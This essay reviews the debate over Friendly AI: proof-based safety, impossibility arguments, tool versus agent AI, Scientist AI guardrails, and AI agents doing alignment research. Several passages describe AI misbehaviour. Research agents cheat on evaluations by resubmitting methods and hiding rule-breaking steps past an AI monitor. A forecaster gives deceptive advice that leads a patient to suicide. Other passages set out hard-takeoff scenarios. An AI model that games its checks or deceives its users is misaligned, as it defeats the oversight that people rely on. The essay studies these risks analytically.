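Proofs that an ordinary program is correct seem to fail less often than proofs of security. Programmers can test the program and discard many false beliefs about it before anyone tries to prove them, and it is easier to define the correct output of a sorting program than to define security against every possible attacker. Friendliness is harder than security both to test and to define. Attackers also publish a cipher's faults, and its designers can replace it, whereas Karnofsky's scenario allows only one attempt.

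MIRI accepted most of this. It concluded that nobody could build an AGI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because nobody could be certain of the definition or the proof. It also thought Friendliness was much harder to define than security because the definition involves so much philosophy. MIRI held that an AI would definitely fail without a proof and might work with one. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", but Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008, so critics had some excuse for thinking that MIRI aimed to prove friendliness in the strongest sense.

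Yudkowsky had described his view more carefully in 2005. He valued proof because it keeps risks from adding up, not because it gives certainty. His model was chip design, where no known algorithm could prove a processor correct unaided within the age of the universe, but a computer can check the proof once people have chosen the intermediate results. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could prove changes to its own code correct in the same way. MIRI added that designers might need this only for an AI's top layer, which controls the rest.

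This answers the charge that the institute promised perfect safety, but not Karnofsky's objection, which was about the size of the remaining risk. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post on LessWrong, used one of the institute's own ideas to argue that if a careful reasoner should assign probabilities even to mathematical statements, it should also assign one to the statement that a Friendliness proof is sound. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues more generally that proofs are unreliable in practice, which limits how much confidence anyone can take from one. If one in a hundred proofs of a given length and difficulty contains a serious error, such a proof alone cannot justify more than about 99 per cent confidence, however small a risk its conclusion states.

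### Hibbard on definitions and politics

Hibbard (2003) raised the problem of definitions nine years before Karnofsky, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a review of the recommendations that the institute had drawn from *Creating Friendly AI*. The recommendations covered how an AI should learn and correct its own top-level goal, but they relied on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without giving a rigorous standard for them. To apply the full definition of Friendliness, an AI would have to know most people well enough to separate what all human minds share from what is individual, and Hibbard thought only a superintelligence could do that. Until it became superintelligent, the AI would have to learn under some other values, which the institute left the programmers to choose.

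A defender replied that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. That is a fair criticism of a design that treats the programmers' description of Friendliness as a guess at the right answer, because the AI can improve the guess only if it already has some standard for judging which guesses are better.

Hibbard also worried about who would supply the missing definitions. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", with corporations giving them the goal of profit and governments the goal of political and military power. Vague terms would let these owners claim to follow the guidelines while serving themselves. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress made would be unworkable. It relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting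 the researchers best able to handle Friendliness. Hibbard thought this was a fundamental error, because the owners would choose the values whatever the researchers wanted. He called for a public movement, enforceable regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) acknowledged that Yudkowsky's newer proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was an improvement. It no longer depended on undefined uses of "valid", "good" and "mistaken", because the AI would work out what people would want and the programmers would not have to say what is good. But Hibbard still could not find any values in the proposal to guide the AI while it was becoming clever enough to do this. He also doubted that the calculation would settle on an answer, because a prediction of what people would want is a spread of possible futures, and there may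 be no single set of wishes that holds across all of them.

Yudkowsky had planned for the AI to leave the problem pending or shut down in that case. Hibbard asked how this would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method, especially if the institute's followers had taken its advice to stay out of politics. He did not expect a small institute to beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he thought the government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who, he said, had been treated the same way after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

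The political objection would apply even if the theory were complete and correct, because it concerns the third test, whether the results would reach the machines that people build. The institute answers that good intentions are useless without knowledge. This justifies the research but does not explain how to make a wealthy owner use the results.

Hibbard's last objection in 2005 was to the institute's hope of proving that an AI's main goal would stay fixed as the AI changed. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements are unprovable in any consistent formal system of the relevant kind, but the theorem does not imply that this statement is one of them. He also relied on the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than people. That argument assumes that people can see that the system is consistent,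 which for a large system they usually can't. Gödel's work does lead to a more specific problem, the Löbian obstacle, for an AI that tries to trust its own proofs in general.

### The impossibility arguments

Other critics tried to show that nobody could ever prove an AI friendly. In 2006 Legg thought he had sketched such a proof, but Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog post itself sceptical of Friendly AI, reported that it "wasn't solid". According to a commenter on the post, the proof's central idea was that showing that an AI is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which may be impossible.

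Legg did establish something close to that idea in his doctoral thesis, for programs that learn to predict sequences of data. He proved that very powerful predictors exist, that they must be complex, and that they cannot be found by mathematical analysis. The third result follows from the second. If someone could prove that a particular predictor was extremely powerful, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one like that, then run the predictor it described. That short program would be just as powerful, which contradicts the result that powerful predictors must be complex.

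The thesis shows that past some level of power, people cannot prove how capable a predictor is, but this does not rule out proving that it is safe. As the commenter on Nintil's post noticed, researchers could prove that an AI is safe if it is powerful, without having to prove that it is powerful. Safety could depend on a feature that has little to do with predictive power, such as a limit on which actions the program can take.

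Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, gave the best-known argument of this type. They started from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that asks the first what it will do and then does the opposite. Alfonseca and colleagues argued as follows:

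1. Suppose that a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always reports correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T, with any input. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T in isolation and, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T finishes.
4. So by examining HaltHarm, Harm would reveal whether T finishes. It could do this for every T, which Turing proved impossible. Therefore Harm cannot exist.

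Rice's theorem generalises this result. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem covers even simple questions, such as whether two programs always give the same output.

These results rule out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but not one that may also answer "I don't know". Designers could run only the programs that such a checker approves. This would exclude some harmless programs, including many versions of HaltHarm in which T never finishes, but the checker need never approve a harmful one. Designers also do not have to check arbitrary programs, because they can write a program and its proof together and discard any design for which they cannot find a proof. *Response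 to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. This program is quite predictable, although the impossibility argument would imply that no program is, and engineers reason successfully about far more complicated software every day.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this reply. They accepted that engineers can verify restricted types of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argued that a superintelligence could help with problems such as epidemics and climate change only if it could run any program, with the state of the world as input. This argument seems to confuse the programs a machine can run with the actions it can take. An operating system can run any program that fits in its memory, yet engineers can still prove that no program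 it runs will write to another program's memory. Similarly, an AI might be able to run any computation internally but still have to pass every action through a part that its designers have verified.

To show how hard such questions are in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues used the "busy beaver" problem, which asks how much a very simple machine can write before it stops. In 2016 nobody knew the answer even for machines with five internal states, because about 40 of them seemed to run for ever but no one had proved that they did. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No general method exists, as the theory predicts, but the collaborators found arguments that worked for each type of remaining machine. Designers can use the same approach on a particular AI, though an AI would be far more complicated.

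Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses a paradox. If somebody orders an AI to disobey, it breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order, but the fault is in the order, and a designer could build a machine that rejects contradictory instructions. Yampolskiy's conclusion also covers only control and safety with 100 per cent certainty, which MIRI had already disclaimed.

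The impossibility arguments are therefore weaker than Karnofsky's, even though they look more rigorous. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that programmers could write a perfectly reliable set of rules for preventing harm, then argued that nobody could check every program against it. Designers can avoid that problem by writing only programs they can check. They would still have to write the rules, which is where Dai and Karnofsky expected things to go wrong.

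### The revival of proof-based safety

Interest in proof returned in the 2020s, with a narrower aim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

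Dai and Karnofsky expected errors in the places that correspond to these components, but the requirements for each are more modest than in the original Friendly AI programme. The specification can cover one type of harm rather than everything people value. The world model needs only the detail relevant to the specification, and where possible it should allow for more outcomes than could really happen, so that the guarantee errs on the side of safety.

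Critics focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the approach only moved the problem, because someone would still have to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He wanted people to spend the time directly on the dangers that concern them. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson urged extreme scepticism about obtaining strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He said that engineers had known the practical limits of verification for decades, and was puzzled that its leading advocates in AI safety had mostly dismissed those limits.

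The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most *ε* if the model is right, and the model has a chance *δ* of being wrong in some way that matters. In the worst case a wrong model always leads to a violation, so the overall chance is at most about *ε* + *δ*. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in a hundred, this bound is about one in a hundred. A better proof could lower it by at most one in a million, so any large improvement would have to come from a better model.

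One supporter of the approach argued online that people have no choice, because complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. He added that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every true safety property has a formal proof. The first point is the institute's old argument in a new setting. The second overstates the theorem, which guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every situation the axioms allow. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in a standard set of axioms for arithmetic and cause harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem its safety cannot be proved from those axioms. Such cases are contrived, and designers can avoid them, as they can avoid HaltHarm.

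The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has been in Britain. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), David Dalrymple suggested that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let powerful AI bring large benefits without harm. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, provided £59 million for a programme he led. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first part of the programme was to create a common language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and checking proofs.

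The programme changed direction in late 2025. ARIA (2025) abandoned plans to select a team for the second part, which was to cover machine learning, and widened the first part into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance of software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* attributes the new focus to AI agents writing software faster than people can check it. Dalrymple has since stopped leading the programme, and ARIA expects to begin its new phase with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme's research area into a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", without cutting any active funding.

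Proof has the best chance of working for software and chips. Engineers can often state exactly what a circuit should do, and they can check the finished circuit against the model they used. AI may also make proofs much easier to produce, which would help with the second test, whether the work can be finished in time. But being good at finding proofs does not ensure that a specification is correct. An AI could have proved Rabin's theorem without detecting that the definition of an attacker was too narrow.

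## The proposal to build tools instead of agents

Karnofsky thought people could avoid relying entirely on a proof by building a machine that works out what to do and tells them, leaving them to decide whether to do it. He called this tool AI and contrasted it with an agent, which carries out its own plans. He complained that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent and had published almost nothing to justify that assumption.

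### Karnofsky's distinction

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example. It considers several routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program isn't trying to bring about any particular journey, so it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions:

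| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the existing data to calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity | The same |
| 2 | Display that action, its likely effects and other high-scoring actions | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate a program's calculation from the action that follows, they can have the program display its answer instead of acting on it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software. Even Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best candidate answers with a score for each.

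The institute had already discussed question-answering machines, which it called Oracle AI, but it usually pictured them as agents locked in a box, whose answers might be attempts to escape. Karnofsky's tool has no overall goal. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. People could use such a tool to examine an AGI's predictions and to test a utility function safely before giving it to any agent. He thought this might help so much that it would make all earlier Friendliness theory moot.

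He also asked which route to AGI would let designers deliberately choose a utility function but not let them instruct the system to report instead of act. Some routes, such as copying and enhancing a human brain that nobody understands, might rule out tools. But he thought most of those would rule out Friendliness theory too.

Karnofsky had heard three replies to his proposal. In one, many people told him that AGI would almost certainly come from an AI rewriting its own code, and that the result would have to be an agent. He doubted both claims. He thought people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and get a better tool. He also expected that any software able to improve itself in this way would already be usable as a powerful tool.

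Other people thought that a tool would have to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed set of data, though it might also collect more by a few simple methods that its designers have approved. If other data would help, it displays a proposal for getting them. People could gradually stop reviewing some kinds of proposal once experience showed that the tool handled them well.

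The third reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would not slow the project down to apply Friendliness theory. He thought the right protection was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### Tallinn's main loop

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In their emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a "Google Maps AGI" that would work as follows:

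1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each outcome with the utility function and keep the best action found so far.
4. Report the best action, with an interface for exploring its consequences.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn this system into an agent by adding a "main loop", a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what to do and then does it. For example, somebody could write a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends that data.

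Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world, and he did not think Friendliness research would prevent that. Tallinn agreed that the research would probably not help much by then, but he hoped it would help somebody build a Friendly AI first.

Tallinn also expected competing groups to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for people. Karnofsky accepted that this pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless person to switch on such a machine would probably win anyway.

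### The institute's reply

In his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky argued that designers of a tool would face most of the same problems as designers of an agent. Either machine needs a model of the world, and its designers need a way to find the user within that model. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in optimising orange sales could not optimise banana sales.

Yudkowsky then went through the parts of the Google Maps AGI that nobody knew how to build. The system would have to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of each plan, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain it. He illustrated the search problem with Rubik's Cube. People can work out exactly what any sequence of moves will do, but researchers still took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. For harder problems, a machine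 would have to settle for a good plan rather than the best one, and which plan it found would depend on its search method as well as its utility function.

Explaining a recommendation is hard too. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended move is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could require plans that people can understand, but then the machine has to choose its words by predicting how the reader will respond.

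Yudkowsky took an example of what might go wrong from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. A machine scored on good results instead of accurate beliefs might give false information that led people to do what it counted as good.

This is a serious difficulty for a machine that selects its explanations by their effects. Karnofsky had instead proposed a fixed display, like a route map, so his proposal depends on whether such a display can make a very complicated plan clear enough for someone to judge.

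Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the obvious design. Leading AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed them, and most software acts without human approval, as when a computer moves data around in memory or a car corrects a skid. Yudkowsky argued that developers usually leave people out of such decisions because getting their advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. He thought society would need full-time specialists to compare the risks of different designs even if tools were the best choice.

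In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so people have an incentive to build them. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. He agreed that a Friendly AI team might use tools in its research if it found a safe way to do so, but did not think this would remove the need for researchers.

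Karnofsky responded with a more precise version of his proposal, which assumed that someone had found an efficient approximation to AIXI. A program based on this approximation would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no instructions for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry out the policy by other means, and automate more of the process only after many good results.

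Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not do this. It predicts its own future inputs, and nobody can tell what its internal programs represent, so nobody can direct it at something in the outside world. He also argued that asking for a plan's effects is not enough, because every plan has countless effects and the machine has to pick out the ones people care about. For example, a plan might free a lot of computer storage by erasing everyone's music.

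Karnofsky replied that software developers had repeatedly solved such problems in practice. Google Maps, for example, does not think like a person, but it makes useful predictions about roads and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a guide to AGI. He pointed to the winning program in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of examining its choices, and he asked for real cases in which the tool approach had failed.

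Both sides conceded some points. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning tool might be the best design, and that leaving out self-modification would remove one part of the work. He also admitted that he had not made much progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions. Muehlhauser, who had read Karnofsky's essay before publication, agreed that the institute had not clearly answered the point about tools, though he thought the point was wrong. Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need a different approach from ordinary software. But he said his first objection, about the danger of relying on a proof, did not depend on tools being safer, because somebody might find another approach safer than the institute's.

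### From assistants to agents

Language models let people see what developers would do with a capable tool. A language model takes in text and produces more text. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it answered questions in a chat window, and nothing else happened until somebody acted on the answer. This was close to the tool Karnofsky had described, although the model did not show its calculations.

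To run a language model as an agent, a developer writes a program that treats some of the model's output as commands. The program carries out each command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again until the task is finished. This is Tallinn's main loop. In March 2023 a developer released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in such a loop.

Within two years the largest companies had adopted the same aim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) said that leading AI companies were focusing on agents that would plan and act on their own across almost all the tasks people do. By February 2026, *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) described parts of the internet filling up with AI systems that run social media accounts and talk to one another.

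Cost helps to explain the change. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of the model behind one AI research agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Much of that saving disappears if a person has to approve every step. Tools are still commercially viable, since chat assistants remain widely used, but a company that sells only tools misses out on work that customers would rather not supervise.

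Karnofsky was right that people could use a very capable system as a tool, and that developers could choose whether it acted. But that choice is not stable, because whether the system acts depends on a short program outside the model, which almost any customer can write. To keep a model as a tool, its owner would have to control everyone who can send it questions.

He seems to have been wrong about who would build agents. He expected the builders to be people who ignored ordinary caution and would have no use for safety research. But Anthropic, for example, builds agents and publishes research on making them safe. Developers might therefore have used a workable theory of safe agents, which strengthens the institute's case against him.

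A critic who had earlier written a rebuttal to Karnofsky went further in a 2021 forum discussion. He argued that agency is like a security hole in software, present by default and hard to keep out of any system with interesting capabilities. He also thought military drones had confirmed his prediction about tools, because the US Department of Defense had retreated from promises that a person would authorise every attack.

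The history of assistants is strong evidence that people turn tools into agents. It is weaker evidence that tools become agents by themselves, because developers wrote the loops and trained models to complete tasks. But Karnofsky's distinction relied on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the action in the code. Nobody writes a neural network's calculations by hand, so it is harder to be sure that its answers are just reports.

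### Scientist AI

The most developed current version of the proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues designed to explain the world without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Karnofsky's tool would search for the best action, whereas Scientist AI estimates how likely a statement is to be true, or an event to happen, given some context.

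Bengio and colleagues want a training objective with only one best solution, the correct set of probabilities, so that more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, citing experiments in which models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

They also try to prevent forecasts from influencing what they predict. The user can ask what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example of the patient, because if the patient would die only after reading the forecast, a forecast for a world without the AI would not predict the death. But the forecast then describes a slightly different world, and people still have to work out what will happen once they have read it.

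Bengio and colleagues propose using the system to help human scientists, to help researchers build more intelligent AI safely, and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause various harms, and block the action if the probability is too high. This use assumes that some people will build agents anyway, which was Muehlhauser's point about the seventh team, but the guardrail cannot protect anyone from a team that leaves it out.

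The guardrail also needs a very strict limit on the risk of each action if the agent acts often, because small risks compound, as they do in Yudkowsky's calculation about self-modification. Even if the guardrail's estimates are correct, a million independent actions that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm have about a 63 per cent chance of causing it at least once. The guardrail would have to lower the limit as the number of actions grew, or assess whole sequences of actions.

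Someone must also define harm. Bengio and colleagues say it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case. They would rely on a system trained to explain human behaviour, so if the system is wrong about what people find unacceptable, the guardrail could allow a harmful action. With limited computing power, developers can only approximate the ideal probabilities. Their 2025 paper is a research plan and does not show that a Scientist AI can match the abilities of agents.

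### AI systems as safety researchers

Karnofsky's boldest claim was that a machine could help so much with the safety problem that earlier theory would no longer matter. Researchers have begun to test a limited form of this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (March 2026) reported an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias in language models with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic studied whether language models could help align themselves. It found that its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

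The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the intended goal). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents could see the scores but not the test questions.

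Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, raising a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the results across tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests gives about 43 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 63. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance on three tests of general ability.

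The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking), with 82 per cent for deception. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. On average the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours, and starting them from a human idea did not improve their results. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried more than 150 methods on most of the failures. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on whether averages or best results are compared. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap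 on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20 per cent. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

Anthropic also had a weaker model work on a stronger one, which matters if people hope to use today's AI to make its successors safe. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its usual safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, close to the released version's 72 per cent. The test covered only the same ten failures, and Anthropic did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

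These systems are agents rather than tools, because they write programs, run them and choose what to try next. They produced more methods than people could have checked by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required a written account of each one. The AI monitor read the code itself to check that any gain came from the agent's own method and not from a shortcut. A search of 1,601 records of the agents' work found cheating in 2.4 per cent. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The monitor that searched the records was also Opus 4.8. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the search had caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to cheat still tended to show in its written reasoning, but warned that this might not hold for future models.

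Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had tests, and contrasted them with problems such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors or getting a model to reveal what it knows. On the second kind of problem, a human or AI researcher can make an error that nobody notices. The study therefore shows that AI can speed up work on failures people know how to measure, but not that it can make Friendliness theory unnecessary.

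Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2012. The programmers of a chess computer do not know its winning moves, but they understand what it has to do and can see whether it wins. He thought it was much less clear how anyone could write a program that would reliably solve a philosophical problem without knowing the solution. AI might help a great deal with those of the institute's questions that end in a proof, because a computer can check the proof. Other questions, such as what a safe goal is, have no agreed test, so people would have to judge the machine's answer using the understanding they had hoped to get from it.

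## The proposal to rely on experiment and on learning from people

Some critics expected people to find out how to make AI safe by working with real machines. They doubted that anyone could write down a safe goal beforehand and prove that a machine would keep it. The institute agreed that an AI should learn what its operators want, but the two sides disagreed about how much this learning could contribute to safety without a theory to guide it.

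### Hibbard's plan to learn from happiness

Hibbard's proposal started from the view that rules for machines would fail. In 1942 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had invented laws for robots, the first of which forbids them to injure people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that every law is ambiguous and needs somebody to judge how it applies, and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he added that there is no safeguard if a machine judges its own case, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges.

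He therefore wanted to shape what the machine wants. His plan used reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out behaviour and repeats what brings it reward:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the result permanently into a much more intelligent machine, so that happy people reward it and unhappy people penalise it.
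3. Have that machine learn to predict people's future happiness, and count the predictions as rewards or penalties too, so that it does not sacrifice their long-term happiness for quick pleasure.

Hibbard saw that simply averaging people's happiness would be dangerous, because it could reward a machine for letting unhappy people die. Suppose nine people score 8 for happiness and a tenth scores 2. The average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother, who values each child and gives most attention where it is needed. By 2006 he had a more exact remedy, counting a dead person as maximally unhappy. If that means a score of 0, the death lowers the average to 7.2.

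He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own, except those that came from serving people, such as an interest in making better predictions. He thought these would be safe because they were subordinate to people's interests. But a machine that misjudged what people want might still collect resources or resist correction in pursuit of the wrong goal. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) devoted a chapter to such behaviour and held that the key to avoiding it was to learn human values accurately.

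### Recognising a smile and classifying it

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by such a picture. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he argued that even simple neural networks can learn to tell such pictures from human faces.

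Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell them apart, but he worried about which of them it would classify as happiness. He illustrated this with a story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to detect cloudy days. A designer who wanted a cloud detector could have supplied the same photographs, and nothing in the photographs showed which detector the designer wanted.

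His example for Hibbard was a machine that learns from 15 items, of which three are human smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". Later it has to label 18 new items, including two human smiles, three smiley faces and some galaxies. There are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways to label the new items, all consistent with the original labels. A learning method will favour some of these, but extra computing power does not make it favour the one its designers intended.

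Hibbard replied that people agree about most classifications, and a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He had already given up the permanent definition of happiness in 2004. In the newer design, one set of learning processes keeps updating how the machine recognises people and their happiness. The people it currently recognises reward it by agreeing with it. Another set learns how to behave, with people's happiness as the reward. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would return, because the machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

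Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone does not determine the classification. But Hibbard's revision was an improvement, because people can label a new kind of thing when it first appears, as long as the machine still depends on their answers. The revision would fail if the machine became able to manufacture agreement before it had learned what agreement is. Hibbard did not claim to have ruled this out. He thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, so in his view "more likely" was "about as good as it gets".

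For a similar reason, Hibbard wanted people and the machine to keep interacting. In his 2005 critique, he preferred this to coherent extrapolated volition, which he read as a plan to compute humanity's wishes once and for all.

By the time of his book, Hibbard listed MIRI among his affiliations and dealt with several dangers that the institute also worried about. One was that an AI may need to be powerful to learn human values, but a powerful AI is not safe until it has learned them. He had found a similar gap in the institute's guidelines in 2003, when he asked what values would guide an AI while it was still learning.

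Hibbard also considered an AI that changes people so that they are easier to please. His remedy was a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the point of view of people at another. For example, if people today judge the outcome, the AI gains nothing by drugging the people of 2050 into contentment. But somebody has to choose whose point of view counts, and values fixed at one date could bind later generations who had good reasons to change them. Hibbard discussed how an AI might adapt as humanity's values evolve, but this raises again the question of which changes the AI has caused.

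Hibbard wanted designers to estimate the probability of failure and minimize it, because proving ethical properties was so difficult. He also wrote a chapter on testing AI systems, which covered the problem that an AI might act in the real world while being tested.

### Goertzel's case for building early machines

Goertzel thought even the theory of safe AI would have to come partly from experiments. The institute had helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. After he wrote about the project in 2010, supporters of the institute told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. He answered in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

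The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably bring about the end of humanity. Goertzel had found no clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose them.
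3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless the AGI began with a provably Friendly design.

He accepted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, but the draft essay *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes him as calling it irrelevant because nobody proposes to build a random mind. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how close designers would come to the mind they intended, which was the subject of the argument about smiley faces.

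Goertzel argued that human values are not fragile, because they have changed throughout history and taken many forms. But all those forms arose in human brains, so they are limited evidence about what would happen to a machine's values. He could not confidently estimate how likely a hard takeoff was or how one would turn out.

His strongest disagreement was about timing. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected machines to reach that level gradually. If so, people would have time to study weaker AGIs first. According to Hibbard, he had suggested in 2003 that a key difference between the two sides was how quickly they expected the change to come.

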